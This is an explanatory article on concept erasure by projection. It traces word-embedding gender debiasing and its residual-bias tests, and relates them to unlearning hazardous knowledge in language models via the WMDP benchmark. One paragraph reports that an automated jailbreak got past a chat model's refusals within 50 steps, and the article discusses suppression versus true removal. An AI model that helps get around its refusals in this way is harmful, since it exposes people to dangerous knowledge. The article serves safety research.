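# What word-embedding debiasing teaches about removing dangerous knowledge from language models by projection

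## Directions, projection and unlearning

Concept erasure changes the vectors inside a language-processing system so that nobody can predict a chosen property from them. An early target was gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many text-processing programs. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found a single direction in these vectors that tracked gender, and removed it from words that ought to be neutral. Three years later Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, recovered much of the bias from the edited vectors, and argued that the direction measures a word's gender association without determining it. Developers now use related operations on large language models to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

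### Words as vectors, properties as directions

Words that appear near similar words tend to have similar meanings, so one can describe a word by counting its neighbours. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives counts from Wikipedia. Near "cherry", the word "pie" appears 442 times and "computer" twice. Near "strawberry" the counts are 60 and 0, and near "digital" they are 5 and 1,670. Each pair of counts is a small vector, such as (442, 2) for "cherry".

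The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are. To calculate it, we multiply the vectors' matching entries and add up the products, which gives the inner product (written a·b), then divide by both lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is 1.00 for cherry and strawberry and about 0.01 for cherry and digital.

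A full count vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero. Algorithms such as word2vec learn vectors with far fewer entries from the same kind of evidence. The embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied was trained on Google News articles and gave each word 300 numbers. They scaled every vector to length 1. A word's position relative to other words carries its meaning, and none of the 300 numbers has a label like "pie".

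Differences between word vectors carry meaning too. In this embedding, "man" minus "woman" is close to both "king" minus "queen" and "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". The second similarity revealed the bias. If many pairs of words that differ mainly in gender also differ by roughly the same vector, that shared difference is a candidate for a gender direction. A direction here is a unit vector (a vector of length 1) that researchers take to represent a property. A word's position along that direction is the inner product of the word's vector and the unit vector.

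The difference between the vectors for two words, such as "she" and "he", only approximates a gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten such pairs, including "daughter" and "son", and the ten differences were not parallel. Some of the words have other meanings (one can "man" a station or "grandfather" a regulation), and any finite body of text adds noise. They therefore took the first principal component of the ten differences, the direction that accounts for most of their variation.

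They also checked individual pairs against lists of words supplied by crowd workers. Sorting words by whether they lay nearer to "she" or to "he" agreed with the workers on 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of the stereotyped ones. With "Mary" and "John", agreement on the words gendered by definition was only 75%. So the direction is a fairly good estimate that depends on the examples used to compute it.

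### Projecting a direction out

Deleting a direction takes one line of algebra. Let v be the direction and x any vector. The component of x along v is the number v·x, and the part of x that lies along v is that number times v. Subtracting this part gives

x′ = x − (v·x)v

Since v has length 1, v·v = 1, so v·x′ = v·x − (v·x)(v·v) = 0, and x′ has no component along v. This operation is called projecting v out of x. In matrix form, it is x′ = Px with P = I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and vvᵀ is the square table of products of v's entries.

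Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let x = (2, 1). Then v·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and

x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The matrix P has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and multiplying it by x gives the same answer. A second vector, y = (3, −1), has a component of 1 along v, and P maps it to y′ = (2.4, −1.8). Both results have a component of zero along v, but y′ is three times x′, so the two are still easy to tell apart. If words of one kind tended to land near x′ and words of another kind near y′, removing the component along v would do little to hide which kind a word belonged to.

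Projection destroys some information, because x and x + 5v both map to x′ and no calculation on x′ can recover which one it came from. But in a 300-dimensional embedding, the other 299 dimensions are unchanged. A property survives if those dimensions also carry it, and we can't determine that from the formula alone.

### Linear and nonlinear classifiers

The usual way to find out is to train a classifier, a rule that sorts vectors into classes. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and compares the sum with a threshold. The boundary between classes is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent, in more dimensions. Course notes from Brown University use logical AND as an example. Each input is 0 or 1, so the sum x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5 only when both are 1.

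There are some patterns that no rule of this kind can compute. The simplest, according to *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course book, is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a rule with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t could compute it. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must both score above t, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The input (0, 0) scores 0 and must not exceed t, so t is at least 0 and 2t is at least t. But then (1, 1), which scores w₁ + w₂, is also above t, even though "exclusive or" is false for that input.

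A nonlinear classifier can separate these inputs by first computing a new quantity from them. Here the product x₁x₂ is enough, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 for the two mixed inputs and 0 for the others. Neural networks learn such quantities from data. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same book, describes a network's hidden layer as re-mapping the inputs into a space where a flat boundary separates the classes. Gonen and Goldberg used another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which classifies a vector by its closeness to chosen training examples.

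After projection removes the component along v, a linear classifier with weights v scores every vector zero, so it can no longer predict the property. A linear classifier with different weights may still succeed, and a nonlinear one may succeed even where every linear one fails, as when the property is the exclusive or of two features. The claim that no classifier can predict the property is therefore much stronger than the claim that the component along v is zero, and a report of successful erasure means little unless the reader knows which classifiers the researchers tried.

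### Hidden states in a language model

A word embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas a language model computes new vectors for each text. The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It has a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. Each of these vectors, for one token at one layer, is called a hidden state or activation. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden states.

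A hidden state usually contains 768 to 12,288 numbers, according to a Northeastern University course page. In the page's example, each word of the five-word text "The cat sat on the" has one vector at each layer from 0 to 12, for a total of 65 vectors. To get one vector for a whole text, researchers commonly use the last token's hidden state or average the hidden states of all the tokens.

A direction in a language model's hidden-state space can represent a topic, just as a direction in word-embedding space can represent gender, and the projection formula is the same. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a property or the answer to a question.

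An embedding is a finished table, whereas a hidden state is one stage in a longer computation. If a developer deletes a direction at one layer, later layers can still use everything else in the vector. Whatever the model learned also remains in its weights, the numbers set by training, unless the developer changes those too.

### Unlearning, and why refusal is not enough

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, where the task is typically to remove particular records. Hazardous knowledge is harder to remove because developers want to eliminate a whole subject, including facts that nobody has listed.

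The developer uses a forget set of text that represents the knowledge to remove and a retain set that represents the knowledge to keep. Training then disturbs the model's behaviour on the forget set while keeping it stable on the retain set. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a biology forget set from research papers and a cybersecurity forget set from passages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

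They had collected harmless texts in the same two fields for the retain set, but they got better results with Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. Retain texts too similar to the forget set tended to bring back what the model was meant to lose. However, general text gives the training little guidance about which knowledge within biology to remove and which to keep. General retain sets are still used. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), for example, uses Wikidata, a large store of general facts.

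Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Li and colleagues argue that unlearning is also needed because refusal leaves the knowledge in place and people keep finding prompts that get around it (jailbreaks). They tried an automated attack on Yi-34B, an open chat model that refused both of their test questions, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. The attack got answers from the ordinary model in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from an unlearned version after 2,500 steps. Two questions are little evidence, and Li and colleagues present the result as qualitative, but it illustrates how developers hope unlearning will keep a model from revealing dangerous knowledge even when its refusals fail.

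The other obvious approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. But most people who adapt a model don't control that data, and further training can put the material back.

How much unlearning must achieve depends on who holds the model. If a company serves the model over the internet, users see only its outputs, and the company can apply unlearning as the last step before release. If the weights are public, anyone can inspect the hidden states or train the model further. Li and colleagues state that their approach does not address relearning in that setting.

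Unlearning also makes models less useful to legitimate users, since defenders need much of the same cybersecurity knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers access to the full model and everyone else the unlearned version.

### Measuring the loss: WMDP and MMLU

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the benchmark that gives their paper its title, has become a standard measure of success in unlearning. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Specialists wrote the questions, at a total cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

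The benchmark is called a proxy because a public test of truly dangerous facts would itself be dangerous. Its questions instead cover knowledge that is close to the hazardous material or leads up to it. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on the public biology questions with its accuracy on 122 others that they judged too sensitive to publish. The two were similar both before and after unlearning.

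A second test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), checks whether unlearning has harmed the model's other abilities. *ICCU* (2026) describes it as having roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to law and medicine. A good result is a WMDP score near 25% with an MMLU score close to its starting value. Both tests are still in use. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports them for Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023 that Li and colleagues also used in their experiments.

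Li and colleagues used their own unlearning method, RMU, to lower Zephyr's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, so the model lost ordinary virology knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

The biology score of 31.2% is about five standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, since the standard error on 1,273 questions is about 1.2 points. The excess may be leftover knowledge, or it may come from the wording of the options, which can make the right answer easier to guess without knowing any biology.

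Even a score of exactly 25%, the level of chance, would not establish that the knowledge had been removed. The evaluators compare the scores that the model's output assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and count the highest as its answer. A fall to chance therefore means that the right letter scores highest no more often than it would by guessing. This could happen because the knowledge is gone (removal) or because something between the intact knowledge and the output has broken (suppression), and both can produce the same score. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a model may hold more knowledge than its outputs reveal.

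Word embeddings had posed the same difficulty in a simpler form. Projection reduced a word's component along the gender direction to exactly zero, yet Gonen and Goldberg could still predict which gender the word had leaned toward. Information that people can still recover after a removal is called residual signal. When a developer deletes a direction and the targeted score falls, the developer still doesn't know what information remains.

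## What clustering, neighbours and classifiers found in debiased word embeddings

Gonen and Goldberg tested two debiasing methods. Hard debiasing, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, edits an embedding after training. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues changed the training itself to produce GN-GloVe (*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, 2018). Both teams defined a word's gender bias as its component along a gender direction, and both methods made that component much smaller.

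### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing starts by deciding which words should be neutral, such as "nurse", and which are gendered by definition, such as "mother". Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 gendered words, trained a linear classifier on them, and used it to label the rest of the 3 million words and phrases in the Google News embedding. They found 6,449 gendered words and treated everything else as neutral.

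Debiasing then takes two steps, neutralising and equalising. Neutralising projects the gender direction out of every neutral word's vector and rescales the result to length 1. Equalising takes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", replaces the parts of their vectors outside the gender direction with the average of those parts, and gives the two words equal and opposite components along the gender direction. If e₁ and e₂ are the equalised pair, e₁ − e₂ is a multiple of the gender direction v. A neutral word w has no component along v, so w·(e₁ − e₂) = 0 and w is equally similar to both. For example, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather" in the original embedding, but is equally close to both after debiasing.

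Crowd workers checked the result by judging the 150 best analogies to "she" and "he" generated from the embedding before and after hard debiasing. In the original embedding, 19% of the analogies struck most workers as stereotyped, and after debiasing 6% did. Scores on standard tests of word similarity barely changed. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased one completed it with "physician".

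That answer was almost certain to change. The usual method is to find the word most similar to doctor − he + she. After equalising, she − he is a multiple of v, which adds nothing to the similarity with any neutral word. Among neutral words, the answer is therefore the nearest neighbour of "doctor". This kind of analogy test only rechecks the gender direction and can't detect gender information elsewhere in the vector.

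### GN-GloVe

Zhao and colleagues objected that hard debiasing relies on a classifier to pick the neutral words, so any mistake the classifier makes carries over into the embedding. They also objected that it removes gender information that some fields need, such as medicine and social science.

Their own method builds on GloVe, an algorithm that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. They split each word's vector into a last coordinate g, reserved for gender, and a part a that holds all the other coordinates. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

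J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is GloVe's usual loss. J_D is minus the distance between the sum of g over the words that are male by definition and the same sum over the female ones, so lowering it pushes the two groups apart in the last coordinate. J_E is the sum of (v·a)² over the neutral words, where v is the average difference between the male and female words in a list of pairs. Lowering it pushes the neutral words' component along v towards zero. Anyone who wants vectors without gender can then drop g and use a alone, while someone who needs gender information, such as a medical researcher, can keep both.

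Because J_E is only a penalty, the component along v shrinks without reaching zero. The average projection of occupation words on "he" minus "she" was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in a hard-debiased GloVe.

Both methods also reduced gender bias in a coreference system, a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues trained one and tested it on sentences such as "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous." With ordinary GloVe, the system scored 30.2 points higher when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of the occupation than when it didn't. The gap was 20.5 points with GN-GloVe, 16.1 with GN-GloVe minus its gender coordinate, and 15.7 with hard debiasing. So debiasing was useful, at least for a task that depends on how close an occupation is to "he" and "she".

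### Clustering the most biased words

Gonen and Goldberg tested whether debiased embeddings still contained information about gender. They took the 50,000 most frequent words and removed those with capitals, digits or punctuation, very long words, and words that are gendered by definition. This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They measured each word's original bias by projecting its vector from before debiasing onto "he" minus "she". GN-GloVe has no earlier version, so for it they used ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. Most of their tests used the original bias as the correct answer. If a word's original bias can be worked out from its debiased vector, some trace of that bias remains.

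The clustering test used the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias. The k-means algorithm sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without access to the gender labels. K-means places two centres, assigns each word to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. If the vectors held no trace of the original bias, each cluster would contain a mixture of male-biased and female-biased words, and the clusters would match the gender labels for about 50% of the words.

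In the hard-debiased embedding, the clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, down from 99.9% before debiasing. For GN-GloVe, the match was 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe.

K-means also tells us something about linear classifiers. The points that lie equally far from two centres form a hyperplane, so every two-way k-means split is a linear rule. Some linear classifier can therefore still sort these 1,000 words by gender with 92.5% accuracy. (Iterative nullspace projection, a later method, goes on deleting directions until linear classifiers fail.)

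### Neighbours and occupations

After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which are also stereotypically female. Gonen and Goldberg based a second measure of bias on this observation, the percentage of a word's nearest neighbours whose original bias was male.

They then computed the correlation between this percentage and the word's original bias. The correlation was 0.741 using neighbours from the original embedding and 0.686 using neighbours after hard debiasing. For GN-GloVe, the corresponding figures were 0.773 and 0.736. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, so a word's neighbours accounted for 55% of the variation in original bias before hard debiasing and 47% after it.

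Both debiasing teams had used a list of occupations, so Gonen and Goldberg repeated the test on it. The correlation fell from 0.747 to 0.606 with hard debiasing, and from 0.820 to 0.792 with GN-GloVe. Hard debiasing thus weakened the grouping of occupations more than the grouping of words in general, while GN-GloVe barely changed it.

### Association tests with first names

The older Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, such as family words and career words. For each target word, we take its average cosine with a set of female words and subtract its average cosine with a set of male words. We add up the results for the family words and subtract the total for the career words. We then shuffle the target words between the two sets many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original.

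Both debiasing methods deal well with words like "girl" and "brother", so a test that used them would be too easy to pass. Gonen and Goldberg used first names such as Amy and Paul. They found these p-values after debiasing:

| Target words | Hard debiasing | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Family and career | 0 | 0.00008 |
| Arts and mathematics | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| Arts and science | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

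All six are below the usual threshold of 0.05, one of them barely. They are weak evidence, however.

A p-value measures how unlikely a difference is under shuffling, not how large it is, and Gonen and Goldberg gave no p-values for the embeddings before debiasing. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) also proved, in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, that the test can find an association for a neutral word when the male and female words differ in frequency. In their example, "door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they used "woman" and "man". The choice of embedding also matters. When Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) hard-debiased a GloVe embedding in *Double-Hard Debias*, only the family and career association stayed significant.

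### Predicting the bias of unseen words

Gonen and Goldberg cared more about programs such as résumé screeners than about analogies, which they called "party tricks". A screener that never sees an applicant's gender can still learn from past decisions to favour some stereotypically male words, and then extend that preference to other words with similar vectors.

Their last test imitates this. They took the 5,000 most biased words, half from each gender, trained a support vector machine with a radial kernel on 1,000 of them, and used it to predict the original bias of the other 4,000. With hard debiasing, it was right for 88.88% of the words, down from 98.25% before debiasing, so its errors rose from 70 words to about 445. With GN-GloVe, it was right for 96.53%, down from 98.65%. Since it wasn't trained on any of these 4,000 words, it must have learned a pattern that gendered words share.

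GN-GloVe did better than hard debiasing on clustering (85.6% against 92.5%, where lower is better) but much worse against the classifier. A developer who ran only one of these tests could pick either method, depending on the test.

### Why the groups survive

Most pairs of neutral words are about as similar after debiasing as they were before, and Gonen and Goldberg give this as the reason for their results. A little algebra shows why. For two words w and u, with w′ and u′ for what remains after projection,

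w·u = (w·v)(u·v) + w′·u′

Projecting out a direction v removes only (w·v)(u·v) from the dot product of two word vectors w and u, and for most words this is tiny. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the components of 327 occupation words along the gender direction had an average size of 0.08. If two words have components of that size and the same sign, projection reduces their dot product by 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. A cosine of 0.5 then becomes 0.497 after rescaling to unit length.

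Strongly biased words lose more, but they can still stay in their groups. Here are four invented vectors with gender on axis 1:

| Word | Before | After deleting axis 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.5, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) |
| receptionist | (−0.4, 0.7, 0.3) | (0, 0.7, 0.3) |
| captain | (0.5, −0.7, 0.3) | (0, −0.7, 0.3) |
| mechanic | (0.4, −0.8, 0.2) | (0, −0.8, 0.2) |

Every word now has a gender component of zero, but axis 2 is still positive for "nurse" and "receptionist" and negative for "captain" and "mechanic". The cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" is 0.99 both before and after the deletion, and the cosine between "nurse" and "captain" only moves from −0.85 to −0.80. K-means can put its centres at (0, 0.75, 0.25) and (0, −0.75, 0.25) and split the words perfectly. A classifier trained only on "nurse" and "captain" could learn to use the sign of axis 2, and would then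 classify the other two words correctly.

Axis 2 could represent the difference between office or care work and work with vehicles, rather than gender. It would still separate the groups if the training text linked the first kind of work with women and the second with men.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed something like this and called it indirect bias. In their example, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured indirect bias as the share of two words' similarity that disappears after projecting out the gender direction and rescaling the vectors. For "softball" and "receptionist", the share was 67%. But this measure only counts similarity that comes from the gender direction. Hard debiasing sets the gender component of every neutral word to zero, so the measure is then zero for every pair of neutral words, however tightly they still cluster.

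Gonen and Goldberg therefore distinguish between what measures a word's gender association and what determines it. The association comes from all the words that a word appears with in the training text, and a projection can set the measurement to zero while leaving most of their influence in place. Theoretical work by Ethayarajh and colleagues supports this. They proved that, under certain conditions, projection can make words neutral with respect to the pairs that define the deleted subspace, but the proof doesn't extend to other pairs. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policeman" or "policewoman", and they suggest that this may be why the clusters survive.

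### Repeating the tests

Other researchers have rerun the clustering test, and the amount of leftover bias they found varies a lot. Ding, Yu and colleagues (*Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, 2021) and Wang and colleagues both used GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. Kenna (*Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, 2021) trained an embedding of only 1,312 words on *Metamorphosis*. The table shows how closely the clusters match the original bias.

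| Test by | Embedding | Before | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg | word2vec | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Kenna | word2vec, tiny corpus | 99.4% | 88.9% |
| Ding and colleagues | GloVe | 100% | 80.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | word2vec | 99.3% | 74.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | GloVe | 100% | 62.1% |

Differences in how the teams chose test words and scaled the vectors may explain part of the spread, but 92.5% is at the high end. The classifier result has held up better. Ding and colleagues got 90.7% with hard debiasing and 98.2% with GN-GloVe.

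The trouble may only be that hard debiasing deletes the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues found that word frequency distorts that direction. When they sampled the sentences containing "boy" twice and retrained the embedding, the length of the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". They therefore deleted a direction related to frequency before hard debiasing, and the clustering match for GloVe fell to 55.5%. However, they had picked that direction from many candidates because it gave the lowest clustering match, so a low score on the same test was to be expected. One set of coreference sentences gives better evidence. The gap between stereotyped and other sentences there fell to 7.7 points, from 19.7 with hard debiasing alone.

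Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, computed a new direction from the 1,000 words nearest to "he" and the 1,000 nearest to "she". Deleting it reduced the clustering match to 53%, almost chance. Here too the test favoured the method, since the 1,000 clustered words were among the 2,000 that defined the direction. Although clustering now recovered almost none of the original bias, a support vector machine still predicted it with 80% accuracy.

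Du and Joseph reduced the classifier's accuracy to 51.8% by first re-embedding the words with a nonlinear method, and clustering scores were also near chance. But the coreference gap was still 13.9 points, barely smaller than the 14.4 they measured with hard debiasing, and accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 80.9% to 68.5% on one dataset.

### How much association should remain

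A perfect embedding might not score 50% on these tests. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) offers two explanations for the surviving clusters, and these tests don't show which is correct. The debiasing may have been incomplete, or the clusters may reflect other relations between words, such as types of occupation, that happen to coincide with stereotypes.

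The words suggest that the groups partly reflect topic. Among the most female-biased words in Gonen and Goldberg's list are "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", and among the most male-biased are "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". An embedding that mixed these words at random would no longer distinguish childcare from sport. But the leftover information is still a problem in résumé screening, because a screener can exploit the groups whatever their origin.

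George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, make a similar point: a word's meaning partly predicts its stereotype, so nobody knows how far apart stereotyped words ought to be. They try to work out how much of an association is due to gender. Suppose "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and that texts call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones. If "engineer" referred to men and women equally often, the rate at which "handsome" accompanies it would change by a factor of

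(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) / (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1) = 6/7

On this account debiasing should remove a seventh of the association and keep the rest.

Removing too much gender information also does harm, because some gender associations are correct. Bolukbasi and colleagues exempted gendered words from neutralising to keep links such as the one between "man" and "father". *OSCaR* (2020) describes a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. After projection, the model gave "follows" a probability of only 16%, and "neutral" 62%, for a pair of sentences connected by a valid gender association.

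## The same tests after stronger erasure

Hard debiasing deletes one direction, which Bolukbasi and colleagues computed from ten pairs of words. Gonen and Goldberg may have recovered so much gender information because projection is too weak, or because one direction was too few and word pairs were a poor way to choose it. Later experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. When researchers learn the directions from data, clustering and linear classifiers no longer detect gender. Neural networks still do. Projection brought them close to chance in only one experiment, where it had to delete more than half of the embedding's dimensions.

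### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the word pairs with trained classifiers. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), needs a set of vectors and a label for each one. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's null space, which contains all the vectors that its weights score as zero. With two classes, this is the same projection as in hard debiasing, with the classifier's weights (scaled to length 1) as the direction.
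3. Go back to step 1 with the projected vectors. Stop when a new classifier does no better than a constant guess.

Each new classifier learns only from what the earlier projections left, so its weights are at right angles to those of every earlier classifier. With two classes, n rounds delete n dimensions. The goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier beats a constant guess.

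The four invented words from the previous section show the effect of a second round. After we delete axis 1, a new classifier would use axis 2 to recover gender. Once we delete axis 2 as well, "nurse" and "mechanic" are both at (0, 0, 0.2), and "receptionist" and "captain" are both at (0, 0, 0.3), so no classifier can recover gender. But if axis 2 also separated office work from work with vehicles, deleting it removes that distinction too.

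For their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words in a GloVe embedding. From these they selected the 7,500 most male-biased, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral words, and ran 35 rounds of INLP. They labeled each word by its component along "he" minus "she", so the method still depends on the old gender direction, but only for labeling. It then deletes whatever else predicts the labels.

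To check whether INLP works merely because it deletes more directions, researchers compared ten rounds of it with deleting ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between two paired words such as "woman" and "man" or "mary" and "john". A linear classifier could identify a word's gender bias with 54.4% accuracy after INLP and 80.7% after the hand-picked deletions. Much of hard debiasing's failure therefore came from the choice of directions, and adding more word pairs would not have fixed it.

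### Mixed results on one embedding

Ravfogel and colleagues then reran the 2019 tests on the GloVe vectors and added a neural network with one hidden layer.

| Test | Before | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Overlap between clusters and gender | 100% | 0.31% |
| p-values of the three association tests | strong association | 0.855, 0.302, 0.761 |
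| Accuracy of a support vector machine with a radial kernel | not given | chance |
| Accuracy of the neural network | not given | 85.0% |
| Correlation between a profession's bias and its neighbours' bias | 0.852 | 0.734 |

The overlap score here is the V-measure, which is zero when the clusters are unrelated to gender, so 0.31% is about as good as possible. (In Gonen and Goldberg's version of the test, the corresponding score is 50%.)

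The same embedding passed four tests and failed two. Gonen and Goldberg had also used a support vector machine, and anyone who repeated only that test would have wrongly concluded that INLP had removed gender, including its nonlinear traces. The neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

A lot of bias also remained on the neighbour test. Before INLP, the neighbours accounted for 73% of the variation in the professions' original bias, and afterwards they accounted for 54% (both figures are squared correlations). Hard debiasing had reduced the corresponding correlation slightly more, although on a different embedding.

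As with hard debiasing, words with similar gender components stay close together. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that deleting a direction changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along it. Projection moves the male-biased and female-biased groups closer to each other, enough to stop clustering from telling them apart, but it does little to separate the words within each group.

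Here too, some of the remaining bias may reflect only topic. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" can still count as male-biased only because it is close to other scientific professions.

### A single projection between two averages

Most of INLP's rounds are unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, noticed that the words at the edges of the two groups determine where a linear support vector machine sets its boundary, while the words inside them have little effect. Deleting the resulting direction can therefore leave most of the two groups separated.

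Their alternative, mean projection, averages the vectors of the male-biased words and those of the female-biased words, then deletes the direction that joins the two averages, so that both groups have the same average. A single projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to get that low. With neutral words as a third class, mean projection needs two projections. Cluster overlap fell to 0.53%.

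Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Mean projection defeats linear classifiers on this embedding by removing one well-chosen direction, which suggests that the higher count partly reflects how INLP picks its directions.

It isn't enough to defeat a neural network, which still identified gender with 81.6% accuracy. The neighbour score was also about the same as with INLP, at 74.5% compared with 73.4%. (Haghighatkhah and colleagues give as percentages what Ravfogel and colleagues report as correlations.)

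The four invented words can show what a nonlinear classifier finds. Before any deletion, the average of "nurse" and "receptionist" is (−0.45, 0.75, 0.25) and the average of "captain" and "mechanic" is (0.45, −0.75, 0.25). Deleting the direction between these averages gives

| Word | After mean projection |
|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.015, −0.009, 0.2) |
| receptionist | (0.015, 0.009, 0.3) |
| captain | (0.059, 0.035, 0.3) |
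| mechanic | (−0.059, −0.035, 0.2) |

Both groups now average (0, 0, 0.25), so no linear rule can score both female-biased words above a threshold and both male-biased words below it. But the first number is close to zero for the female-biased words and about four times as far from zero, whether positive or negative, for the male-biased ones. A classifier that squares this number can sort all four words correctly.

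Haghighatkhah and colleagues also investigated why INLP had improved the embedding's agreement with people's judgements of word similarity. The correlation on the SimLex-999 test had risen from 0.373 to 0.489, and Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested that gender components had been distorting the similarities. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues deleted 35 random directions without targeting gender, the correlation rose to 0.447, so most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions. One mean projection followed by 34 random deletions gave 0.478 on average over 500 runs.

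The association tests have a similar problem. Mean projection plus random deletions matched INLP's average score for family and career words. For arts and science words, INLP changed the association from 0.467 to −0.310, so it now ran against the stereotype. The p-value of 0.761 did not show this reversal. The later rounds of INLP therefore changed the test results without clearly removing more gender information.

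They also did more damage. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked at the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words, 120 neighbours in all. INLP replaced 43 of them and mean projection replaced 8.

### Erasing with kernels

If the remaining information is nonlinear, an obvious response is to erase it with a nonlinear method. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) does this with kernels. A kernel is a similarity function that equals the inner product of two vectors after a fixed transformation has given them new features. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree two adds products such as x₁x₂, which a classifier needs to compute "exclusive or".

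They searched for a direction to delete in this larger space by training a classifier to predict gender while adjusting the projection to stop it. They then trained a neural network to convert the results back into the original kind of vector, which other programs can use.

Before erasure, classifiers with polynomial, radial and several other kernels identified gender from GloVe vectors with more than 99% accuracy. After erasure, when the classifier used the same kernel and settings as the eraser, its average accuracy ranged from 49% to 75%, depending on the kernel. The method therefore gave fair protection against the classifier it was designed to defeat.

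This protection didn't carry over to most other nonlinear classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with a polynomial kernel was right 59% of the time with the same settings and 98% of the time with different settings. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel Ravfogel and colleagues had used for erasure, and combining kernels didn't help.

Each kernel and choice of settings defines its own feature space, and deleting a direction in one space may leave the property easy to read in another. The experiment deleted only one direction in each space, as hard debiasing had done in the original space, so it didn't test everything that kernels could do. Ravfogel and colleagues call protection against a varied set of nonlinear classifiers an open problem.

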